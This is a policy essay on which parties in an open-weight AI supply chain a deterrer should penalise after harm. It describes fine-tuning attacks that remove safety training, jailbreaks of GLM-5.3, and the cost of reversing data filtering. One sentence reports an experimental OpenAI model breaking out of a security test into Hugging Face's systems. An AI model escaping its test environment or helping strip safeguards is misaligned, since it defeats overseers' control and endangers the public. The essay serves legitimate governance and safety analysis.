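# Choosing Whom to Punish When Harm Passes Through an Open-Weight AI Supply Chain

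## The four links and the choice among them

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. When somebody commits a crime with such a model, several other parties have usually helped make it possible without taking part. One organisation trained the model, another may have retrained it, others stored or ran it, and somebody supplied the chips. A government, coalition, regulator or court that wants to prevent further crimes (the deterrer) must choose which of these parties to threaten with a penalty. Legislators and judges have faced similar choices about banks, gun dealers and file-sharing sites. The choice is harder with open-weight AI because the parties are often in different countries, do not know one another, and lose control of the model at different times.

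### From training to use

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a neural network that determine what output it gives for an input. A developer sets them by training the network. Its computers repeatedly run the network on a very large body of data, measure how far each output is from the right one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The largest open model from a Chinese laboratory in each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news summary of a report by the model repository Hugging Face. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

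Open release means publishing those files. According to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, it matters because other people can then run, adapt and deploy the model without continuing to depend on its maker. Open release usually falls short of open source in the full sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

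Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it can make the model safer or more dangerous. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that it requires no knowledge of how the original developer built the model and can happen without the developer knowing. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten hostile examples, for less than twenty cents.

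GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, illustrates the supply chain. The Chinese company Z.ai, which does business in China as Zhipu AI, trained the model and launched it in August 2026. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, lists 4 September as the release date and counted about 410,000 downloads within the first month. Z.ai is the *base developer*, the first link in the chain. Anyone who downloads the weights and trains them further becomes a *fine-tuner*, the second link, though European guidelines give fine-tuners a developer's duties only if they modify the model significantly.

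The third link is the *host*, and hosts come in two kinds with very different powers. A repository host, such as Hugging Face, stores weights and lets other people download them. It can decide which uploads to check, what to display about a model's origin and whom to let in, but it sees nothing of what a downloader does afterwards. An inference host runs the model on its own machines and sells access, so each request passes through its hands and it can refuse a request or close an account. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, likens such hosts to application developers in their ability to monitor use. These are large businesses. Fireworks, one inference host, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's programming interface had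 handled at the end of March, by the figures of Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

The *compute provider* is the fourth link. It supplies chips or rented computing power at more than one stage of the chain. The base developer needs a lot of computing power for training, the inference host needs a steady supply to serve customers, and the fine-tuner may need very little. The *end user* is at the end of the chain, and is the person who types the request and may commit the crime. A firm that builds a product on the model is near the end user in the chain, unless it also retrains or hosts the model.

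Real chains don't always have four separate links. Some users skip the host's machines, since free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of open models on ordinary computers, where no company can monitor their use. Other parties hold two positions at once. Nvidia and AMD posted more new model repositories on Hugging Face in 2026 than any other companies, with more than 200 each, many of them adapted to the company's own chips. A penalty on either company would therefore affect both a compute provider and a modifier of other people's models.

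### Why nobody can take a release back

A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut an account, according to a digest of MIT Technology Review reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). The developer can also change the safeguards when a new danger appears. Once the weights are public, the developer loses these controls. It cannot find every copy, see what people do with the copies, or stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

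As a deterrent, punishing the base developer after a release can affect only later releases, by that developer or by others who take note, because the released model cannot be recalled. Punishing an inference host can still stop use of the existing model, but only on that host's machines.

The contrast between open and closed models has limits, since Qi and colleagues' attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. OpenAI could at least alter or withdraw that service. Open weights can also help defenders. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious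 code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A penalty harsh enough to end open releases would also have deprived Hugging Face of that model.

### How large the chain is

Hugging Face, the largest repository, grew from 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 to more than 3 million at the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Of these models, 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026) count about 1,500 mainline open models, those on which the rest of the field builds. So there are few base developers worth threatening with punishment, but a huge number of possible fine-tuners. Most fine-tuners' low download counts don't remove the risk, since one dangerous derivative can cause harm if the wrong person gets it.

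Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how widely a single base can spread. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000, presumably based on a wider count. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August ranking, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that repackages models to make them easier to run and fine-tune.

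Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and that the gap has since widened. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations published were adaptations of Chinese models. For an American deterrer, the fine-tuner or host will therefore often be in the United States and the base developer abroad.

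Open models are also only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla puts the average lag at about four months. The lag is longer for hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of roughly half a year earlier. These are lags behind models on public sale, and the laboratories may have had equally capable ones in private for some time before. Still, a deterrer who sees a dangerous ability appear in a closed model has little time to write a law, perhaps half a year,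 before anyone can download something comparable.

### What people do with these models

One documented misuse of open models is making sexual images of real people without their consent. Partnership on AI refers to real incidents, though it does not count them, and lists what each party could do about the problem. The base developer can screen its training data, the fine-tuner can add filters, the host can take down models made for this purpose, and the application builder can detect such images and let people report them.

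Cyberattack is the more alarming and less settled case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the security firm Irregular also found real ability. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

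All of this evidence comes from tests of what the model can do. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert could find no serious attack that anyone had publicly attributed to the model. Lambert took this to weaken the case for banning open models. It does somewhat, but a month is a short time, and attackers seldom disclose which model they used. A deterrer deciding what to do about GLM-5.3 in late 2026 would therefore be acting mostly on a forecast of harm.

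### What a deterrer can threaten

Deterrence by punishment means threatening a party with a penalty if it commits an act, so that it decides not to. The strength of the threat depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A firm that considers only expected costs would treat a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine about the same as a certain fine of $1 million. Neither would stop the firm if it expected to gain $2 million from the act.

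An enabler is a party whose earlier act made someone else's crime possible or easier. Threatening to punish an enabler works only if the threat changes what the enabler does and that change reduces what criminals manage to do. A penalty can make a developer test more before release, or a host remove more files, without hindering criminals.

The main penalties differ in who can impose them and in what they require.

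| Penalty | Who imposes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | A court, when a victim sues | A defendant whom the victim can identify, with assets within the court's reach |
| Fine | A regulator or court | A rule already in force, and a party that can pay |
| Prosecution | A state | A suspect whom the state can name and bring to trial, and usually proof of intent or knowledge |
| Sanctions | A government or coalition | A target that needs to deal with people or banks under the government's authority |
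| Loss of access to markets or chips | A government or coalition | A target that needs those customers or that hardware, and few other sources of either |

Different links are open to different penalties. In a survey of possible liabilities, Gomes lists claims under the European Union's revised product liability law against those who deploy modified models, export-control penalties for suppliers who divert chips, and liability for compute providers who neglect to check their customers. Some of the listed liabilities are still proposals. For example, holding a platform liable for hosting "unattested" deployments would require a system for certifying what runs on which chips, which Gomes wants governments to build.

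The last two rows of the table blur an important distinction between punishment and restriction of supply. *Punishment* responds to something a party has already done, while *restriction of supply* limits what a party can get or provide from now on, whether or not it has done anything wrong. American export controls on advanced chips are a restriction. The US Justice Department's action against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 is punishment for breaking that restriction. Deterrers use both, and sometimes describe one as the other. In 2026 American officials considered measures that could have kept American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report discussed in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Such a measure would have taken customers from the Chinese developers regardless of their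 individual conduct, and would also have burdened American users. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

A restriction can work even on a party that threats don't deter, because it removes the means to cause harm. But it works as a deterrent only if good behaviour can avert or lift it. If a developer expects to lose its chips whether or not it tests its models, the restriction gives it no reason to test them.

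### Three answers that may not agree

In an invented case of the image abuse described above, a developer in one country publishes an image model after carelessly screening its training data. An anonymous fine-tuner trains the model to produce sexual pictures from ordinary photographs. A repository with offices in the deterrer's capital stores the result, and somebody downloads it and makes pictures of a colleague. Most people would blame the user and the fine-tuner first, because they meant the harm. The developer could perhaps have prevented it with the least effort, by screening the data properly. The repository is the only party with a known address and a local bank account.

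The answers depend on the facts of the case. If an intruder uses GLM-5.3 to help with a break-in, the intruder is the most culpable. Z.ai could have shipped better safeguards, although a fine-tuner might have removed them. An American court could reach an American inference host far more easily than the intruder or Z.ai, but the host had no part in the crime if the intruder ran the model on a private machine.

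One response is to match each party's duties to what it controls. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal argues that developers should answer for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. The founder also argues that governments should block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Wang and colleagues also want regulation to cover the whole chain of risk behind a particular use, not just the model.

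This is a sensible way to assign duties before any harm occurs, but it is less useful once somebody has breached a duty and the deterrer cannot find them. Several parties may each have had enough control to prevent the harm, and the principle gives no way to rank them. The party with the most control over the dangerous step may also be known only by a pseudonym. In the image case, a deterrer who went strictly by blame would pursue two people it might never identify while the model stayed available for download.

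## Establishing what each link contributed and controlled

A threat of punishment can influence only the choices a party has, so before choosing whom to threaten, a deterrer has to find out what each party knew, what it could have changed, and when it could still have acted. In the image-abuse case, the developer screened its data badly long before the fine-tuner downloaded anything, and the repository may have learned of the model only when a victim complained.

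### What each party knew and could change

In this table, "release" means the publication of the base model's weights.

| Party | What it could know | What it could change | Before release | After release | Once someone reports misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its data, its test results, and the changes others are likely to make | Data, safeguards, and whether to publish at all | Full control | Control over later models only | Can warn hosts and users, but can't recall copies |
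| Fine-tuner | Its own data and purpose, but often little about how the base was trained | How its version behaves, and whether to share it | None, since it lacks the weights | Full control until it shares its version | Can delete its upload, but not other people's copies |
| Repository host | What uploaders declare, what a scan of the files reveals, and how many people download them | Which files it stores, and who may download them | Can set conditions for uploads | Can check, label, restrict or remove files | Can remove the file and preserve the uploader's records |
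| Inference host | Customers' requests and the model's answers, if it screens or keeps them | Which models it runs, for whom, and with what filters | None | Continuous control on its own machines | Can close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model |
| Compute provider | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses, but seldom what for | Who can buy chips or rent machines | Can refuse a large training run | Can end a rental, but can't retrieve chips it has sold | Can end a rental and preserve customer records |

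The base developer makes its decisive choices before release, so the deterrer should focus on what the developer could have foreseen at that point. Because later training can remove a model's safeguards, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls on developers to assess the full range of versions others might make, as well as the one they publish.

A fine-tuner knows its data and purpose better than anyone, but it may not know how its changes affected the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a modifier can accidentally make a model more dangerous, for example by improving a legitimate skill that also has a harmful use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. A weakened safeguard is therefore poor evidence of intent.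 The fine-tuner's choice of data, or the description it wrote for the upload, will usually be better evidence.

Some contributors don't appear in the table. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (standing instructions that an operator gives a model), operational control and records, the application layer, and the people who do the work. Different parties control these components, and each can be more or less open. Publishing the weights opens only one of them. An inference host may still hold the only records of what a customer did, and the developer may have kept its training data secret.

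A deterrer can use this list to trace a harm back to the component it depended on. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, which criminals built on the open model GPT-J and used to write malware and fraudulent emails. Its builders needed GPT-J's weights. They also describe an open dataset, widely used to train image models, in which investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse. The people who compiled that dataset contributed to whatever those models learned from it, even though they weren't developers, fine-tuners, hosts or compute providers.

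### The counterfactual test

A party can have had a lot of control and still have made little difference. To measure the difference, the deterrer compares the harm to be expected given what the party did with the harm to be expected if it had done otherwise, with all the other available models, hosts and chips still in place:

contribution = (chance of harm × size of harm, with the act) − (chance of harm × size of harm, without it)

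Suppose a developer publishes the first downloadable model that can help an amateur carry out a certain cyberattack, which would cause $1 billion in damage. Some attackers would manage without the model, so the chance of an attack in the next year would be 1% even if it were never released. The release raises that chance to 4%, adding $30 million of expected harm ($40 million minus $10 million). If a rival would have published an equally capable model three months later, the release added only three months of extra risk, and its contribution falls to about $7.5 million.

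Suppose that nine comparable models are already public when a tenth developer publishes its own. If the chance of an attack rises from 3.9% to 4%, the tenth release adds $1 million in expected harm. The same reasoning applies to a repository that stores a file already available on nine other sites, or to a compute provider whose customer could rent the same machines from another provider. Each party's contribution depends heavily on who acted first, even if all ten did the same thing.

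Testing whether one party's action made a difference creates a problem when many parties do the same thing. If ten repositories host a dangerous file, each can truthfully claim that removing its copy would have changed almost nothing, yet the file would have been much harder to find if all ten had removed it. A deterrer that tests each repository separately will excuse them all. It also needs to ask what would have changed if the whole group had acted differently, and then decide how much of the group's contribution to assign to each member.

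Small additions can also accumulate. If ten releases each raise the chance of attack by 0.3 percentage points, the $3 million of expected harm each one adds may look tolerable, but together they add $30 million. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn of this pattern in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and advise developers to also consider the absolute risk of a release, since a series of open models could reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump.

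The deterrer should also apply the test using only what the party could have known when it acted. A developer can compare its model with those already public, but it can't be sure what a rival will publish next month. If the law discounted a developer's contribution because a rival soon released a similar model, any developer could release its model and gamble that a rival would do the same.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

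OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether a hostile fine-tuner could raise the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. High capability in biology means that the model can give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

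Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the part of an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using OpenAI's best in-house methods, they trained versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They then compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High.

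In biology, hostile training raised the scores substantially. The retrained model still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. It was generally the most capable open model, though often by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. Every model, including o3, failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High capability, and the company released it.

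The study's researchers gave hostile training only to gpt-oss, so they underestimated what attackers could get from the rival models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model. The comparison with o3 is an imperfect measure of what gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because OpenAI can cut off a customer's access to o3.

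The conclusion also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be well below High in hacking. About a year later, GLM-5.3, an open model, completed some multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. Irregular used different exercises, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a developer releasing a model in late 2026 could not rely on the 2025 comparison.

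Other developers have been slow to follow OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests done before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, treats such tests as a necessary step. A developer that skipped them can't say how much its release added. The deterrer can still estimate this itself by downloading the model and its open rivals and running the tests afterwards.

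To separate the developer's contribution from the fine-tuner's, Hacker and Holweg suggest in *The regulation of fine-tuning* keeping a copy of the unmodified base model and giving it the same inputs as the modified one. If the base model behaves acceptably under standard tests, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification or to how someone used the model.

Comparing only the released gpt-oss model with the version fine-tuned for misuse could attribute too much to the fine-tuner. On one set of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat OpenAI's estimate of an expert's score. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals, and a model that merely stops refusing can only use knowledge it already had. The fine-tuner is responsible for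 removing the refusals, but the developer is responsible for that knowledge. A fairer comparison would include a third version of the model, with its refusals removed and nothing else changed.

### When a fine-tuner counts as a developer

Running such comparisons on more than a hundred thousand derivatives would be impractical, so lawmakers have mostly identified the fine-tuners who matter by how much computation they used in training. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

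The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. If a developer uploads its model to a repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's indicator of such a change is training that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

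If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A modifier that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties for such models.

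The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test and describes it as primarily forward-looking. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission might still pursue a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. It is also unclear what counts as a separate model, which, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), leaves doubt about whether the rules cover some modified models.

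California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set fixed thresholds for compute and cost. It would have covered a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the modified version. This would have closed a gap in responsibility by placing the burden on a developer that can't control copies of its model. Nobel and colleagues argue that developers of open frontier models could not have met the bill's requirements.

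A harmful modification can use far less compute than these thresholds, as a hypothetical example shows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning it for a harmful purpose on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total, takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

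| Test | Line for this model, in FLOP | Size of the line compared with the harmful fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, a third of the original training | 6 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 times |
| EU guidelines, if the modifier can't learn or estimate the original figure | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 280,000 times |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 million times |

The base model would have been too small for SB 1047 to cover, so neither version would have fallen under the bill. Under the EU test the number of parameters cancels out, so the result depends on how much data the modifier adds. The modifier would need 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used, to cross the threshold. Williams and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Qi and colleagues' hostile fine-tune, which used ten examples, would be smaller still.

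Lowering the EU threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose a hospital adapts the same model with 20 billion tokens of medical text. It uses 2,000 times as much computing power as the harmful fine-tuner but stays far below the current threshold. Any threshold low enough to cover the harmful version would also cover the hospital's, along with a great many other harmless projects. A compute provider would also struggle to identify the harmful fine-tune by its size. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the base model takes about 12.5 million chip-hours to train and the harmful fine-tune takes about eight. A cloud company would notice the base model's training run but has little reason to examine a job as small as the fine-tune.

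Compute tests also miss what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that they all count the computing used to train a model and that none imposes a duty based on the computing used to run it. An inference host can therefore run a dangerous model at enormous scale without crossing any of them.

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with fine-tuners. A government could regulate them directly. It could then intervene against a dangerous modification, but it would have to supervise thousands of people and firms, many of them small. It could instead require base developers to guard against modifications. This would keep the number of regulated firms low, but many possible measures, such as vetting modifiers or revoking their access, are impractical once the weights are public. Or it could rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence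 lawsuits, in which victims may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong. Williams and colleagues favour guidance now, duties on base developers once governments regulate those developers, and duties on some fine-tuners later if the harm persists.

Their proposed test for those fine-tuners relies less on compute. It would apply only to someone who modifies an already regulated model. The fine-tuner would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had some other reason to believe that the modified model could be unacceptably dangerous. Heavy use of compute would be one such reason, perhaps starting at 10% of the amount that brings a base model under regulation. The fine-tuner would then have to register and show that it had either not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or dealt with the risk.

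This test would cover the harmful fine-tune in the example, provided the law already regulated the base model. But it depends on proving what the fine-tuner knew, and a person who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to register. Hacker and Holweg similarly propose combining a compute threshold with a review of the risks that a modification creates or increases. They are concerned about someone who takes a model with systemic risk and trains it on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to test the result for safety.

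The EU has since adopted one rule that applies regardless of compute. Amendments described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to anyone who puts such a system on the market for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and to deployers who use it for that purpose. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The fine-tuner in the image-abuse case had this purpose, so the size of the training run would not matter. But the ban covers only AI *systems*, and under the Act a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A fine-tuner who uploads only weights could argue that the ban applies to whoever builds the app.

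## Finding who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost

Once a deterrer knows what each party controlled, it can ask which of them could have prevented the harm with the least expense and trouble. Economists and lawyers call that party the cheapest cost avoider. Threatening to penalize it is appealing because a party that can easily avoid a penalty will probably do so, and everyone else gives up little for the added safety. The idea comes from accident law and needs some adjustment for a supply chain in which several parties can each prevent part of the harm and one of them may want to cause it.

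### Tests from accident law

On 4 January 1944, the crew of a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier. The lines failed soon afterwards, and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its owner's attendant had been away for 21 hours. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

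The American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a party should take a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

If a barge has a 2% chance of breaking loose and losing a $500,000 cargo, for example, it is worth paying up to $10,000 for an attendant who would prevent the loss. Hand put no figures on the actual case, but held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours. The owner could recover only a third of the damage caused by the sinking from each of the two companies behind the tug, and had to bear the remaining third. It bore that share, even though someone else's mistake had set the barge adrift, because a cheap precaution would have limited the damage.

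The legal scholar Guido Calabresi widened the calculation in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). According to a survey on the legal site FindLaw, he argued that accident law should, besides doing justice, minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions by injurers and victims, spreading losses through insurance, and running the system. On this view, some accidents are worth tolerating, because spending $3 million to prevent $1 million of harm, for example, makes society $2 million poorer.

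A court that applies Hand's formula has to estimate B, P and L itself. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that the court take on the easier task of deciding only which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party would decide which precautions were worth buying and would pay for accidents even if it had not been careless, which lawyers call strict liability. Calabresi and Hirschoff compare their approach to the law professor Marc Franklin's argument that hospitals and blood banks should be strictly liable when a transfusion gives a patient hepatitis. A patient can't inspect the blood, but a blood bank can choose its donors and look for better tests.

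Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the same choice between strict liability and liability for carelessness as a core dispute about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Under either rule, someone has to know what the available precautions cost and how much harm they prevent.

### What a developer can do

The best-studied precaution for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A keyword list flagged any document containing at least two suspect terms, such as "pathogen", which came to about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The stronger filter discarded every flagged document. The weaker filter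 did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it discarded only the flagged documents that a small classifier also labeled harmful.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. If the cost grew in proportion to the amount of text, filtering 15 trillion tokens for a much larger model would cost roughly $240,000 in computing, plus the wages of the experts who decide what counts as dangerous.

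O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. In the question format that was hardest to guess, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke those added safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, so filtering also protects against fine-tuning by people who mean no harm.

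That durability is less impressive when measured in money, because the attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or around $100 at the same assumed rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that more training steps would cost an attacker very little. They think the real obstacle is finding good data, since the collection they used and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to create. But once somebody publishes the data or a retrained model, everyone else can get it for free.

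The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Filtering seems to work well for precise facts but poorly for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text. Its success with biology therefore doesn't show how much harm better data screening would have prevented in the image-abuse case.

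Later experiments suggest that filtering can be improved. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing power. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the data weakened a model only on viruses, and that larger models took more resources to restore.

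In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added periodic training steps that made the model worse at medicine while it was learning everything else. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to restore a billion-parameter model's normal performance on medical articles, against 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold increase, but one modern chip could process that many tokens in about half a minute. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more retraining, probably in part because O'Brien and colleagues measured recovery by answers to factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted text. A deterrer should therefore be wary of a developer's claim that its safeguard is "twenty times more durable" unless the developer also states how much computing the attacker would need.

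A developer can filter its training data at low cost only before it trains the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that it is hard to remove knowledge a model has already learned, so a developer that decides to filter later may have to retrain the model. To encourage filtering while it is still inexpensive, the threat of punishment has to reach the developer while it is choosing its data.

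Part of the cost also falls on people other than the developer. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal institute LawAI, observes that measures near the start of the chain are blunt because most dangerous knowledge also has good uses. A model without virology knowledge is of little use to a vaccine researcher, and the researcher's loss belongs in B even if the developer loses nothing. The loss would probably be greater if hacking knowledge were removed, because the same code can find a security flaw for an attacker or for someone trying to fix it.

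Testing before release places a different kind of burden on the developer, because a test prevents harm only if the developer responds to a bad result by delaying the release, changing the model or keeping the weights private. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends outside audits and the most intensive testing for models more capable than the best closed ones, and simplified tests for models well behind them. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, yet Anthropic still got past the model's safeguards easily.

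### What the other links can do

A repository host's costs depend on how many uploads it examines. At Hugging Face's 2026 growth rate of some 1,700 public models a day, running a basic $50 safety test on every new model would cost about $31 million a year. Testing only the 1.5% of existing repositories that account for nearly all downloads would cost a little over $2 million, but would miss a dangerous model that only a few people want. In the image-abuse case, the host might not need a test. If the fine-tuner advertised the model's purpose, the host could find it by searching the descriptions at almost no cost, although the next uploader could choose a blander description. Tools can also infer which base model a file descends from, but an uploader can defeat them with some effort.

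An inference host can screen its customers' requests and the model's answers. It can also notice when a customer pastes dangerous documents into a prompt, which data filtering doesn't address. However, monitoring costs money. *Mapping AI Policy* makes the general point that controls near the point of use can be more precise but may burden companies that lack the resources or incentive to apply them well.

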